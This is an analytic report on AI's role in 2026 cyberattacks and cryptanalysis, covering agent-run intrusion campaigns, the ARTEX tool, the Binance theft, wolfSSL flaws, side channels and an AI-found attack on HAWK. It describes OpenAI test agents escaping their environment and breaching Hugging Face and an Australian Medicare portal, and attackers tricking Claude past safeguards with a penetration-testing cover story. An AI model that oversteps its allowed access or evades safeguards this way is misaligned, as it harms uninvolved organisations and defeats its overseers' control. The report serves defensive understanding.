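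Security researchers outside Anthropic criticised the report for leaving out indicators of compromise, technical traces such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, which other companies could use to search their own networks for the same intruder. Anthropic didn't name the victims either, so outsiders can't check the attribution or the 80–90% estimate. The company also had a commercial reason to publish, since the report recommends AI for defence. But Anthropic disclosed that its model invents logins, which it probably wouldn't have done if it only wanted to advertise the model.

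A more basic problem is that Anthropic could see only the work done with Claude. If the operators did some by hand or with another company's model, Anthropic would have missed it and overestimated Claude's share.

### Firewalls, a spoiled zero-day and a six-hour theft

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, an attacker using commercial AI services broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. *Threat Actor Leverages AI to Breach FortiGate Devices*, by the incident-response firm Arete, summarises Amazon's investigation of the campaign. The firewalls' management pages were open to the internet, with weak or reused passwords and no second login factor, so the attacker did not need a zero-day vulnerability.

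This attacker used AI in nearly every phase to plan, write scripts and choose the next step, including when taking over some victims' account systems. The scripts often failed in unusual environments, and the attacker struggled against victims that had installed patches and set permissions properly. AI seems to have multiplied the number of attacks in this case without making each one much better.

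In May, Google reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working zero-day exploit. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the exploit bypassed the second login factor in a popular open-source administration tool. AI had helped with the most expensive phase of the attack, developing the exploit, but the group's mistakes in implementing it probably interfered with their plan to use it on a mass scale. Google thinks its discovery of the plan may also have prevented the attack.

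In the second quarter of 2026, Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated an attacker who had broken into an organisation's cloud systems, probably for money. According to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks*, the attacker then used a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions to plan, build and run a credential-theft campaign in less than six hours. The campaign's AI agents scanned for vulnerable systems, fixed errors as they came up and kept changing the internet addresses they attacked from. They stole thousands of credentials belonging to other organisations. The traffic looked legitimate because it came from the first victim's cloud account.

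Accounts of this case differ on whether the attacker or the AI agents made the initial break-in. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* attributes it to the agents and includes it in the six hours. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* counts the six hours from after the attacker had compromised the cloud resource, which fits Help Net Security's description better. If NDTV's account is right, the six hours exclude the initial break-in but include writing the tools, which would once have taken a programmer days.

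Google published the case in a September 2026 report, where it also said it had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous pipeline against real targets. It had, however, found Chinese espionage groups trying to build something similar. One group had used Gemini to design a system that would observe a target, reason about it and act. Google disabled the group's accounts and other assets while the system was still at the design stage.

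### Hundreds of agents against print servers

In late August 2026, attackers began exploiting two previously unknown flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that after the flaws became public, security researchers used language models to build working exploits within a day. Three days later, a criminal campaign was under way.

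The security firm GreyNoise tracked a campaign in which an attacker used hundreds of AI agents to break into PaperCut servers. The agents used Codex, OpenAI's coding software, with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to GreyNoise figures reported by NDTV, the attacker went from an empty workspace to running code on the first victim's server in just under four hours. Once the wider campaign began, the agents broke into at least 11 organisations in 26 seconds. In total, they compromised at least 440 servers belonging to 395 organisations in 48 countries. They took login details from 280 victims and more sensitive secrets, such as those that protect a whole network's accounts, from 147.

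Riley reports that in one case the attacker went from a first foothold to control of the network's administrator account within minutes. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took more than five hours to reach a comparable goal. The difference is probably due to the victim's network being much easier to attack than AISI's, not to DeepSeek's model being better at hacking. The NCSC suspected that many British companies' networks were also easier to attack than AISI's.

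### exploit_agent

By the time of its next quarterly report, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, the company had found its first fully automated pipeline. The software, called exploit_agent, was on a server that its operator had left open to the internet. It was connected to several language models, some of them running on local hardware, and worked in a loop:

1. Watch popular web applications for new security patches.
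2. Compare the code before and after each patch to work out which flaw the developers fixed.
3. Write an exploit for the flaw.
4. Run the exploit, with no person approving it.

Flaws like these, which already have a patch or a public description, are called n-days. They are easier to find than zero-days because the patch shows where to look. Attackers can keep using them as long as some administrators haven't installed the patch, and an AI agent that analyses every patch on the day of its release leaves administrators less time to install it.

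The server also held data stolen from victims, along with scripts for guessing passwords and for installing webshells, small programs that let an intruder control a web server remotely. Another script removed webshells that rival attackers had left. The operator seemed most interested in French websites in media, entertainment and education.

NDTV points out that Google hasn't shown that any exploit written by exploit_agent led to the stolen data, and hasn't disclosed the number of victims. The password-guessing scripts could explain the thefts just as well. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human* reports that a note in the configuration file described the system as a "pilot", so it may have been new. The discovery is good evidence that somebody built and ran a pipeline with no human in it, but much weaker evidence that the pipeline worked.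 An agent can launch a broken exploit as easily as a working one, and hundreds of PHP exploits that didn't work had appeared online a few weeks earlier.

Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking attacker who sent orders over Telegram to an agent running on a DeepSeek model. The agent found targets, obtained exploit tools and started attacks on its own, but the confirmed damage came from flaws that the attacker exploited by hand.

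Google counted an average of eight exploited zero-days a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026, with 22 in August 2026. If the 2026 average covers January to August, the other seven months averaged about 9.4, slightly more than in 2025. The August jump could be the start of a trend or the work of a few busy groups. The counts also don't show how many of the exploits involved AI.

Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months of its November report, or between mid-February and mid-May 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. Google has an interest in this forecast, since its own *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* promotes the company's defensive products alongside the finding. But the forecast doesn't require much further progress, because the Astra models had already carried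 out such attacks on a simulated network by the time Google made it.

### ARTEX and similar tools

Few criminals need to build anything like exploit_agent, because free tools already do most of what it does. One is ARTEX, an open-source program for penetration testing, the authorised hacking that companies pay for to find their own weaknesses. A developer using the name Autumn-27 released it in July 2026. According to Shivam's *ARTEX explained*, the operator types in a target and an objective in ordinary language, and ARTEX splits the objective into tasks for specialised agents. These agents run existing hacking tools and choose their next step based on the results. The operator can watch on a dashboard and intervene.

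On 13 November, the FBI warned that a variety of attackers had used ARTEX against organisations since at least August. In some intrusions they had gone from first targeting a victim to holding privileged access in under three hours. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* lists these cases:

| Operation | Attempted | Known result |
|---|---|---|
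| Attack through the software company ConnectWise, by the China-aligned group Storm-0940 | More than 2,250 customer environments | At least 162 compromised |
| Espionage by the Chinese group Vapor Panda | More than 200 organisations in 14 countries | At least nine compromised |
| Attacks on three South Korean banks | Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana | Personal data of about 67,000 people exposed |
| South Korean criminal gang, seven suspects arrested | More than 90 organisations | About 8.2 million records stolen |

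Some news reports greatly overstated the success of the ConnectWise attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* says that it "enabled access" to the 2,250 environments, but a later FBI statement in Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026) describes "attempted authentication". The 162 known successes are about 7% of the attempts.

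The Vapor Panda figures are harder to reconcile. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that the group breached about 140 targets in 11 days, while the table gives nine. Both figures come from the security firm CrowdStrike. The two articles may define a breach differently, or one of them may have confused attempts with successes.

ARTEX users can tolerate low success rates because each attempt costs very little. The program has no AI model of its own and works with Claude, GPT and many others, but the FBI found that attackers mostly chose DeepSeek's Flash models, which are cheap and showed no observable safeguards when the attacker described the work as penetration testing. GTG-1002 had to trick Claude with a similar story, and Anthropic eventually noticed. Nobody monitors an open model running on the attacker's own hardware, and a cheaper model is good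 enough if the targets are weak.

Some attackers don't pay for the AI they use. In 2026, Mandiant responded to several break-ins in which the intruders used the victim's cloud account to run language models. Help Net Security reports that the charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some cases and reached $1 million in the worst. The thieves resell this access for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens. Between 3 October and 5 November, Amazon's decoy systems also recorded ARTEX agents searching for credentials to AI services. The Vanguard USA reports that the attackers used stolen credentials to pay for the models that searched for more. In September, Google had named the price of good models and computing power as one of the main barriers for attackers, but stealing both lowers that barrier.

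Autumn-27 took ARTEX down on 8 October because of the abuse and denied any involvement in the attacks. Copies, modified versions and a commercial edition still circulate. Shivam reports that Check Point Research found 2,557 systems that had hosted an ARTEX dashboard, of which 1,608 were publicly reachable in early November. Arete was tracking about 4,100 internet addresses that might host the program. These figures don't show how many attackers use ARTEX, because some installations may belong to legitimate testers and others are behind firewalls, where scans can't find them.

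Attackers use several similar tools. Google saw one, CAIRN, during an intrusion in the US aerospace sector. It also saw a modified version of another, PentAGI, scanning organisations in Asia from late August to early October. The tools mostly exploit simple flaws. ARTEX does best against systems that get little attention, such as supplier portals, employee apps and old services that nobody has retired.

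Google says these tools "trade stealth for velocity". They send bursts of requests, leave recognisable traces in the code they write, and repeatedly create accounts or probe the same service. A security team has a good chance of noticing the attack, but it may have less than three hours to respond.

### Two breaches with no malicious user

Criminals or spies directed all the operations described so far, even when they left most of the work to agents. But in two incidents in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems although nobody had asked them to.

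In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

In the July incident, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, with some of their safeguards turned off, when the agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) summarises the main findings of OpenAI's technical report. The agents found publicly exposed Hugging Face credentials and used them together with flaws in the company's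 systems. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of the machines that process the company's datasets, gained full control of at least one production server and downloaded four private code repositories.

An internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol carried out most of the attack, and Sol itself was involved in parts of it. OpenAI describes the actions as unintended and as a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the tests. The agents therefore broke into a real company as a way to get a result on an evaluation.

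Hugging Face noticed the attack before it knew the source. Gokmen (2026) reports in *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing, carried out cyberattack* that the company had announced the week before that an autonomous agent system had driven the intrusion "end to end". Hugging Face's co-founder suspected an AI company because the agent was so sophisticated. OpenAI detected the suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after its agents were last inside Hugging Face. It told Hugging Face the next day and made the incident public on 21 July.

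This case is better evidence of what agents can do than most of the criminal ones. Investigators of a criminal attack must infer how much a person contributed from the attack's speed and the files left behind, but OpenAI ran these agents itself and knows that nobody directed them towards Hugging Face. The target was also a real technology company with its own security staff. However, the models lacked safeguards, so the case is a poor guide to what their public versions would do.

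The two breaches also complicate threat models, which normally start with an adversary who wants something from the victim. A company can usually guess which of its assets a thief or spy would want, but it has no similar way to guess which of its systems might help somebody else's agent finish a task. Having nothing worth stealing therefore protects a company less than it used to.

### What detection leaves out

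Real attacks include some conditions that the simulations left out. Zero Energy had no security team, employees or forgotten servers, while the victims of ARTEX and the PaperCut campaign had some or all of these. The real attacks also continued to later stages, such as stealing records and copying out data, whereas a password hash was enough to prove success in the simulations. These cases suggest that agents of moderate skill can already do serious harm to badly maintained networks. They are much weaker evidence about well-defended networks, where the FortiGate attacker, for example, struggled to make progress.

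Investigators can count only detected attacks, and they found many of these because the attackers were careless. The operator of exploit_agent left a server open to the internet. GTG-1002 ran its campaign through Anthropic, which monitors its users and found the 832 accounts it banned in the same way. Check Point learned about ARTEX users partly by getting into the databases of ten badly configured installations.

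This also affects Google's remark about stealth. Suppose agents carry out 100 noisy intrusions and 100 quiet ones, and defenders detect 80% of the noisy ones but only 10% of the quiet ones. The defenders would know of 80 noisy intrusions and 10 quiet ones, and might conclude that nearly 90% of intrusions by agents are noisy, when the true figure is 50%. The tools Google examined do leave traces, but nobody knows how many attackers use quieter ones.

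A company may discover a break-in without realising that an agent was responsible. Superhuman speed was the main clue in several of these cases. An agent that logged in with a stolen password, worked only in office hours and paused between commands would look much like a human intruder or the employee whose password it used.

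## Getting a secret key without breaking the cipher

An intruder who can log in as an employee can often also reach the company's cryptographic keys or the machines that use them. Theft, errors in the encryption code and side channels all appeared in the earlier attack tree as ways to get a key without breaking the cipher's mathematics. In the largest theft so far, the victim's own AI tool helped the attackers. AI agents have also found many errors in encryption code and have run side-channel attacks in laboratories.

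### A sound cipher in faulty code

Billions of devices use wolfSSL, an open-source cryptography library, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*. In March 2026, Claude Mythos Preview found an error in how the library decrypts some messages protected with AES-GCM, a common way of using the AES cipher.

AES-GCM encrypts a message and computes a tag, a 16-byte check value that depends on the encrypted text and the key. The recipient's software recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the two tags differ. An attacker who alters the message without knowing the key has to guess the new tag. A 16-byte tag has 2^128 possible values, so each guess has a 2^-128 chance of being right.

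wolfSSL's code took the length of the tag from the incoming message. As Anthropic's *ANT-2026-P23DVQM2* explains, the code rejected tags longer than 16 bytes but accepted tags as short as one byte. An attacker who intercepted a message could therefore change the encrypted text, cut the tag to one byte and try all 256 values of that byte. One of them is certain to work. In AES-GCM, flipping a bit of the encrypted text flips the same bit of the decrypted text, so someone who knew where the amount stood in a payment order could change it this way.

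AES-GCM itself was sound. Its protection against forgery assumes that the recipient checks a long tag, but wolfSSL's decryption code sometimes checked only one byte. The encryption code already refused to produce tags shorter than 12 bytes by default, and the fix applied the same minimum to decryption.

The serious flaw let an attacker forge messages without learning the key or reading the text, but it affected only applications that accepted this message format from untrusted senders. Anthropic found it by analysing the code and had not run the attack when it reported the flaw.

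Anthropic (2026) listed twelve flaws in the wolfSSL library on its disclosure dashboard on 2 November. Six made the library accept a forged message, signature or certificate, and five were memory errors. With a forged certificate, an attacker can pose as a bank's website without having the bank's key.

The twelfth flaw came closer to exposing secrets. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SB4PHA43*, wolfSSL reused nonces when it encrypted some internet connections with ARIA, a South Korean cipher. A nonce is a number that must never repeat under the same key. If two messages share one, an eavesdropper who knows the first message can read the second, up to the length of the first. Reuse can also reveal the secret value used to compute the authentication tags, though not the encryption key.

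The company that maintains the library, also called wolfSSL, reports that it was already spending thousands of dollars a month on testing with Claude Opus and other models, and that none of them had found these flaws. This is good evidence of Mythos Preview's skill, since the company was admitting a failure of its own tests. A patched library protects a router or a door lock only once the manufacturer sends out an update and the device installs it.

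### How a computation leaks its key

Code that always gives the right answer can still leak a secret while it runs. Waligóra (2025), in *Large Language Models in side-channel cryptanalysis*, had GPT-4 attack a password check on a small processor. Guesses beginning with A, B or C each took 224 processor cycles, while a guess beginning with D took 268. The check stops at the first wrong letter, so the extra time meant that D was right and the program had gone on to the second letter. An attacker can find each letter in turn this way, so a password of eight lower-case letters takes at most 26 × 8 = 208 guesses instead of 26^8, or about 209 billion.

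Keys can leak in the same way. To sign a message with RSA, a computer raises a number to a secret power, the private key. Cloudflare's *No, AI did not break post-quantum cryptography* (2023) describes a simple method that goes through the key's bits one at a time. The computer squares its running result for every bit, and also multiplies if the bit is 1. For the four-bit key 1011, the steps are:

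square, multiply, square, square, multiply, square, multiply

An attacker who can time only the whole run learns that the key contains three 1s, which leaves four of the 16 possible keys. An attacker who measures the chip's power use can see the separate steps and read the key from them, because "square, multiply" means 1 and "square" alone means 0.

The usual remedy for timing leaks is constant-time code, which takes equally long whatever the secret is. In this example, the computer would always multiply and ignore the result if the bit is 0. Power use still varies slightly, because a chip uses more energy when more of its bits switch. A defense called masking splits the secret into random parts and computes on each part separately, so the attacker needs many more measurements.

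Waligóra also asked GPT-4 to repair the password check. Afterwards, the check took 1,708 cycles for a wrong letter and 1,704 for the right one. GPT-4 concluded that the leak was gone, but if the four-cycle difference is consistent, an attacker who can count cycles exactly can still find the password.

Experts make such mistakes too. NIST's *CVE-2025-9231 Detail* describes a timing leak in OpenSSL, one of the most widely used cryptography libraries, that might let an attacker recover a private key over a network. The leak affects only one signature algorithm on one family of processors, and the person who reported it measured the leak but did not attempt the remote attack.

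### Trained networks and agents

AI helps with side channels in two very different ways. One is through a neural network trained for a single measurement task. The attacker runs a device like the target with known keys and records its power use or radio emissions. The network learns which patterns in these recordings, called traces, go with which key values, and the attacker then gives it traces from the real target. According to Cloudflare, researchers have used machine learning for this since about 2010 and deep learning since 2016.

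These attacks work because the attacker can recover a key in pieces. A 128-bit AES key has 16 bytes with 256 possible values each, so testing each byte separately means checking 4,096 candidates instead of 2^128. In *Machine Learning-Based AES Key Recovery via Side-Channel Analysis on the ASCAD Dataset*, Poudel and Rahimi (2025) recovered a key byte from about 65 traces. They used public recordings of a simple 8-bit chip with a fixed key, which is an easier target than a well-protected modern device.

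The other way is to have a language-model agent run the experiment, which includes writing the code, taking the measurements, choosing a statistical method and interpreting the results. Waligóra connected GPT-4 to a laboratory board and asked it to find the first byte of an AES key. The model wrote the test program, recorded 200 traces in about ten seconds and identified the right value. GPT-4 completed six of eight such attacks and GPT-4o completed all eight, some of them with hints. However, the analysis tool had access to the key and showed the model which candidate was correct, which a real attacker would have to work out.

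Later agents handled harder measurements:

- Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SCA-GPT*, gave three open models specialised tools and a knowledge base built from 155 documents. On measurements from smart cards and other chips, the models succeeded at 88–95% of security assessments, in about four minutes each. A plain agent succeeded at none, so the tools and the knowledge base were essential. The assessments test whether a device leaks, which is easier than extracting its key.
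- Gurram, Idowu and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous LLM-Orchestrated Side-Channel Extraction Against Fully Unrolled and Masked Architectures*, had an agent analyse an AES chip design that buries the useful signal in noise. When the standard method failed, the agent switched to subtracting a baseline measurement, which raised the correlation with the secret data from about 0.11 to over 0.318. A stronger correlation makes the key easier to find, but it is not yet the key.
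- Gagnerot (2026), in *Revisiting a Masked AES Side-Channel Attack in half a day with AI*, worked alongside a language model on recordings of a chip that masks its data and shuffles the order of its steps. The model reproduced a published attack within an hour. Together they then cut the number of traces needed for the full key from 15,000 to 10,000.

Gagnerot's result is the best evidence that agents save experts time, since it took only half a day of his attention. He is an expert at a company that sells software for such attacks, and he concludes that a human is still necessary.

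Models are much better at writing this kind of code than at explaining why a device is or isn't secure. *CESBench* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models. The best score was 95.1% on programming tasks, but 58.8% on judging security claims and justifying the verdict. On average, the models correctly labelled 88.5% of the claims as true or false, but their reasons for those correct verdicts earned only 53.4% of the marks.

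This weakness probably hurts defenders more than attackers. An attacker can check a recovered key by decrypting a message with it, but a manufacturer has no equally simple test that a device is secure, so it depends on the reasoning being right. GPT-4's incorrect assessment of its own repair is an example of this risk.

In all of these key-recovery experiments, people had set up the measuring equipment or recorded the traces beforehand. An agent that works only over the internet can't attach a probe to a smart card, though it can measure response times.

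Agents can also look for new side channels in software. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis*, built a system that found 39 previously unreported measurements that an ordinary iPhone app can take without special permissions. Even without the previously known channels, the system could identify which of 100 apps was in use with 95% accuracy. This threatens users' privacy but doesn't reveal keys.

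### The Kyber scare and the March 2026 review

Dubrova, Ngo and Gärtner trained a neural network on power traces from a device running a masked version of Kyber, a post-quantum algorithm that NIST had selected as a standard way for two computers to agree on a secret key. A news headline in early 2023 overstated this work, announcing that AI had helped to "crack" the algorithm.

Cloudflare, which had already deployed Kyber, replied that the algorithm was not broken and that this use of AI was more than a decade old. Devices that an attacker can measure, such as smart cards, needed better protection against the leak, but websites could keep using Kyber.

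In their March 2026 review, *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI*, Mothukuri and Parizi separated trained networks from language models more carefully. They rated the networks strong on side channels, citing one that recovered a full AES key from a single power trace of a protected device. They considered language models useless at cryptanalysis, with "zero percent" success against modern encryption, and attributed this to the models' basic architecture.

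The evidence for that second verdict was weak even in March. The review relied on a decryption test in which the best model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024. Human experts can't decrypt a properly encrypted AES message without the key either, so a score of zero doesn't show that a model is bad at cryptanalysis. The argument from architecture also depends on the model doing the calculations itself, but an agent can write a program and run it. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had found better mathematical attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a shortened version of AES.

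### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest exchange. The previous record was the $1.5 billion stolen from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025, according to The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026). The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean state-sponsored group, and North Korea denied involvement.

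Binance published a preliminary report five days later. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) and Khaleej Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer before $6.3-billion attack* (2026) give this sequence:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June | An engineer on the wallet team tried to install an AI coding tool and downloaded tampered software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the passwords and other credentials, but the attackers had learned who worked on the team. |
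| September | A second employee went through a sham recruitment process, including a video meeting with the head of a fictitious company. The "coding assignment" he downloaded infected his work computer. |
| 20 October | From that computer, the attackers used an internal Binance AI tool to take control of two wallet engineers' machines. On one they found permission to deploy programs on Binance's servers. |
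| 29 October | With stolen credentials, they deployed a program and ran the script that moved the funds. |

Attackers gained control of Binance funds through an internal service that signs transactions, according to Fakti.bg's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack*. Binance kept the funds in hot wallets, which are connected to the internet so that customers can withdraw money quickly. A cryptocurrency transfer is valid if it carries a signature made with the wallet's private key, so an attacker who can get the service to sign a transfer doesn't need a copy of the key.

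Whether any keys left Binance has not been established. The day after the theft, Goncalo Magalhaes of the security firm Immunefi said that no keys had leaked and that Binance's own systems had signed the withdrawals (The National, *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn*, 2026). Binance's findings, published later, fit his account. The attackers moved 233 million units of the currency XRP in four minutes. They also used a feature of the Ethereum network to keep moving funds after Binance halted withdrawals, so they had some lasting control even without a stolen key.

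Magalhaes also saw no sign that the attackers had used AI. Binance's report later described AI use, but in only one step. UA.News' *Expert says Binance’s internal AI was used in hack* reports that Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, considers the hijacked internal tool the new element. The tampered software, fake recruiter, malicious file, reused credentials and overly broad permissions required no language model.

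Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, emphasized AI more, arguing in Asianet Newsable's *Binance Co-Founder CZ Warns AI Is Making Hacking Easier* that AI can now search code for flaws far more thoroughly than people could, which puts every bank and exchange at risk. His warning is fair in general, but it doesn't fit this theft well, because the attackers got in by tricking employees into installing malicious software. Nothing in Binance's account suggests that AI had found a flaw in its code.

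Segal's view fits the evidence better, although the attackers may have used AI for a step that didn't require it. For example, they could have used a language model to write the recruiter's messages, but nobody has shown whether they did. It is also unclear how the internal tool gave them control of two more computers. If it had permission to run commands on them, an ordinary administration program with the same permission would have worked equally well. AI mattered more if the attackers persuaded the tool to do something it was supposed to refuse.

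### Why a longer key doesn't help

Doubling an AES key from 128 to 256 bits would not have made the wolfSSL forgery harder. It took at most 256 attempts at either length because the attacker was guessing the authentication tag, not the key. The longer key would roughly double the work of a side-channel attack that recovers the key byte by byte, since the attacker would have 32 bytes to find instead of 16. Binance's signing service would have signed the thieves' transfers regardless of key length.

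Software with code errors needs to be updated quickly, and devices that strangers can handle need constant-time code and masking. A company can guard against theft by limiting what its signing service will approve and requiring a second check on large transfers. The consultant Christian Haschek warns in KBC's *AI could increase cyber-heists, experts warn* that such protections work only if the machines and people that sign transactions are secure. The second check should therefore run on a machine that can't be reached from the first engineer's laptop.

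## The attacks on HAWK and on shortened AES

On 28 July 2026, Anthropic published two attacks by Claude Mythos Preview that, unlike the wolfSSL forgery and the Binance theft, target the mathematics of the cryptography. One weakens HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, so much that its designers withdrew it. The other speeds up an attack on a version of AES shortened from ten rounds to seven, and is useless to a real attacker.

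Neither attack came from a neural network trained on encrypted data. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) distinguishes that older approach, which feeds a network samples of plaintext, ciphertext or keys, from AI cryptanalysis, which targets the algorithm. Both attacks contradict the March 2026 conclusion that language models are useless at cryptanalysis.

### How HAWK hides its key

A digital signature shows who approved a message. The signer computes it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Large quantum computers could break most of the signature schemes in use today, so NIST is running a competition for replacements. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) lists HAWK among the nine schemes remaining in May. HAWK was the only one based on lattices, according to The Hacker News (2026).

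A lattice is a regular grid of points, like the corners of the squares on graph paper, but usually in hundreds of dimensions. A basis is a set of arrows from which you can reach every point of the grid by adding and subtracting. HAWK uses the simplest grid, the points with whole-number coordinates. The private key is a basis of this grid. The public key gives the lengths of its arrows and the angles between them, but not their directions.

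In two dimensions, the private key might be the arrows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Their squared lengths are 5 and 2, and their dot product, which fixes the angle between them, is 2×1 + 1×1 = 3. The public key is the three numbers 5, 2 and 3, and the attacker has to find two whole-number arrows that fit them. This can be done by hand in a few seconds, but HAWK-512 uses the same problem in 1,024 dimensions, where nobody knows a fast method. The attacker can use any solution, even one that differs from the owner's key, because it also produces valid signatures.

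Cryptographers call this the lattice isomorphism problem because the attacker is looking for the hidden transformation between two lattices, the plain grid and its disguised version.

### The symmetry that Mythos Preview found

An automorphism is a transformation that maps a lattice onto itself, such as a quarter turn of a sheet of graph paper. In 2025, van Gent and Pulles, in *HAWK*, showed that an attacker who knew an automorphism of HAWK's lattice beyond the obvious ones could halve the scheme's bits of security. They knew of no such automorphism and said at the time that their work did not affect HAWK.

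Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, describe how the attack obtains one. HAWK packs its coordinates into polynomials, and there is a simple operation on these that flips the sign of every odd power:

3 + 5x + 2x² + 4x³ becomes 3 − 5x + 2x² − 4x³

The attacker can't flip the private key without knowing it. But the public key contains enough information to search for the difference between the private key and its flipped version, and that difference supplies the missing automorphism. For HAWK-256, a small version that the designers published as a target for attacks, the steps are:

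1. Use the public key to compute a new lattice with 256 dimensions instead of 512. One of its shortest arrows describes the difference.
2. Look for the shortest arrows. The new lattice has such a regular shape that the attacker can search it in blocks of at most 129 dimensions.
3. Use a quick odd-or-even test to pick out the right arrow, then turn it into a working private key with the method of van Gent and Pulles.

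Earlier attacks on this kind of problem used complex conjugation, a different symmetry of the polynomials. Using that symmetry in the same construction would give a lattice of 384 dimensions, and the search would be much slower.

### From 2^64 to 2^38

Nearly all of the attack's computation goes into finding short arrows. The usual estimate for one search is 2^(0.292 × β) operations, where β is the number of dimensions in a block. For HAWK-512, the attack reduces β from 452 to 257, so the exponent falls from 132 to 75. Straznickas and Weis also estimate the computation for the whole key recovery in gates, the elementary logic operations of a computer chip.

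| Version | Largest block, before and after | One search, before and after | Whole attack in gates, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 211, 129 | 2^62, 2^38 | – |
| HAWK-512 | 452, 257 | 2^132, 2^75 | 2^150, 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 940, 513 | 2^274, 2^150 | 2^288, 2^182 |

Anthropic's announcement gives 2^64 as the amount of work previously needed to attack HAWK-256, while the paper gives 2^62. The new attack takes about 67 million (2^26) times less work than the first figure and about 17 million times less than the second. Straznickas and Weis recovered the private keys for two HAWK-256 public keys, and each recovery took a few hours on one server with 96 processor cores.

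The attack's running time still grows exponentially with the size of the key. On a single core, the same program took 19 seconds for a toy version of size 64 and 8.6 minutes for size 128. One search for HAWK-512 takes about 2^34 times as many gates as one for HAWK-256. If HAWK-256 takes three hours, HAWK-512 would take the same server about six million years.

Nobody can break HAWK-512 today, but it has lost too much of its security margin to become a standard. NIST's lowest security level requires a scheme to be at least as hard to break as AES-128, which NIST estimates would take about 2^143 gates. HAWK-512 used to meet that requirement, but the estimate for breaking it is now about 2^108 gates, too low by a factor of 2^35. The true number may be even lower, because 2^108 is an upper limit based on a proof, and a rougher estimate from how such searches behave in practice gives about 2^81.

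### The HAWK team's response

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June. On 29 July, the day after publication, Ars Technica's *Mythos attack on 3rd-round PQC algorithm candidate puts it out of commission* (2026) reported that HAWK was out of the competition.

The designers could have doubled the key size, since HAWK-1024 still comfortably meets the security threshold that HAWK-512 misses. But HAWK's appeal was its efficiency. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* that people could still use HAWK securely, but not efficiently enough for it to compete. The attack does not apply to Falcon, a related signature scheme, or to the lattice standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

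Van Gent thinks that the work with Pulles was only "one modest step" short of the attack, and most of the other parts also existed already. The method for searching the new lattice in blocks adapts one that Ducas had published. Ducas says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that a last step is easier because you know where you want to go. According to Leiden University, a human researcher reached similar results later that week.

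The step looked larger beforehand. NIST's review of the second round, which Straznickas and Weis quote, noted that earlier techniques "currently appear inapplicable" to the kind of numbers HAWK uses. The human result is also weaker evidence than it seems if its author already knew that an attack existed, because knowing that helps a researcher decide which ideas to keep pursuing. The fairest reading is that Mythos Preview took 60 hours to finish an attack that specialists had nearly all built and might well have finished themselves within a year or two.

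### Seven rounds of AES

AES-128 encrypts 16 bytes at a time by putting them through ten rounds. Each round replaces every byte using a fixed table called the S-box, rearranges the bytes, mixes them in groups of four and combines them with part of the key. (The last round leaves out the mixing.)

Cryptographers attack versions of AES with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin the full cipher has. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) puts the best earlier attacks at roughly 2^16 operations for five rounds, 2^40 for six and 2^100 for seven. The best attack on all ten rounds is only about four times faster than trying every key.

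Mythos Preview improved a 2013 attack on seven rounds of AES. It is a chosen-plaintext attack (the attacker picks the texts to encrypt) and a meet-in-the-middle attack, which saves time by using a large table. Suppose someone encrypts a message with one three-digit key, then encrypts the result with a second. Trying every pair of keys takes a million attempts. An attacker who has the message and the final ciphertext can instead encrypt the message with all 1,000 possible first keys and store the results in a table. They then decrypt the ciphertext with all 1,000 possible second keys and look for a match in the table, which brings the total to 2,000 operations.

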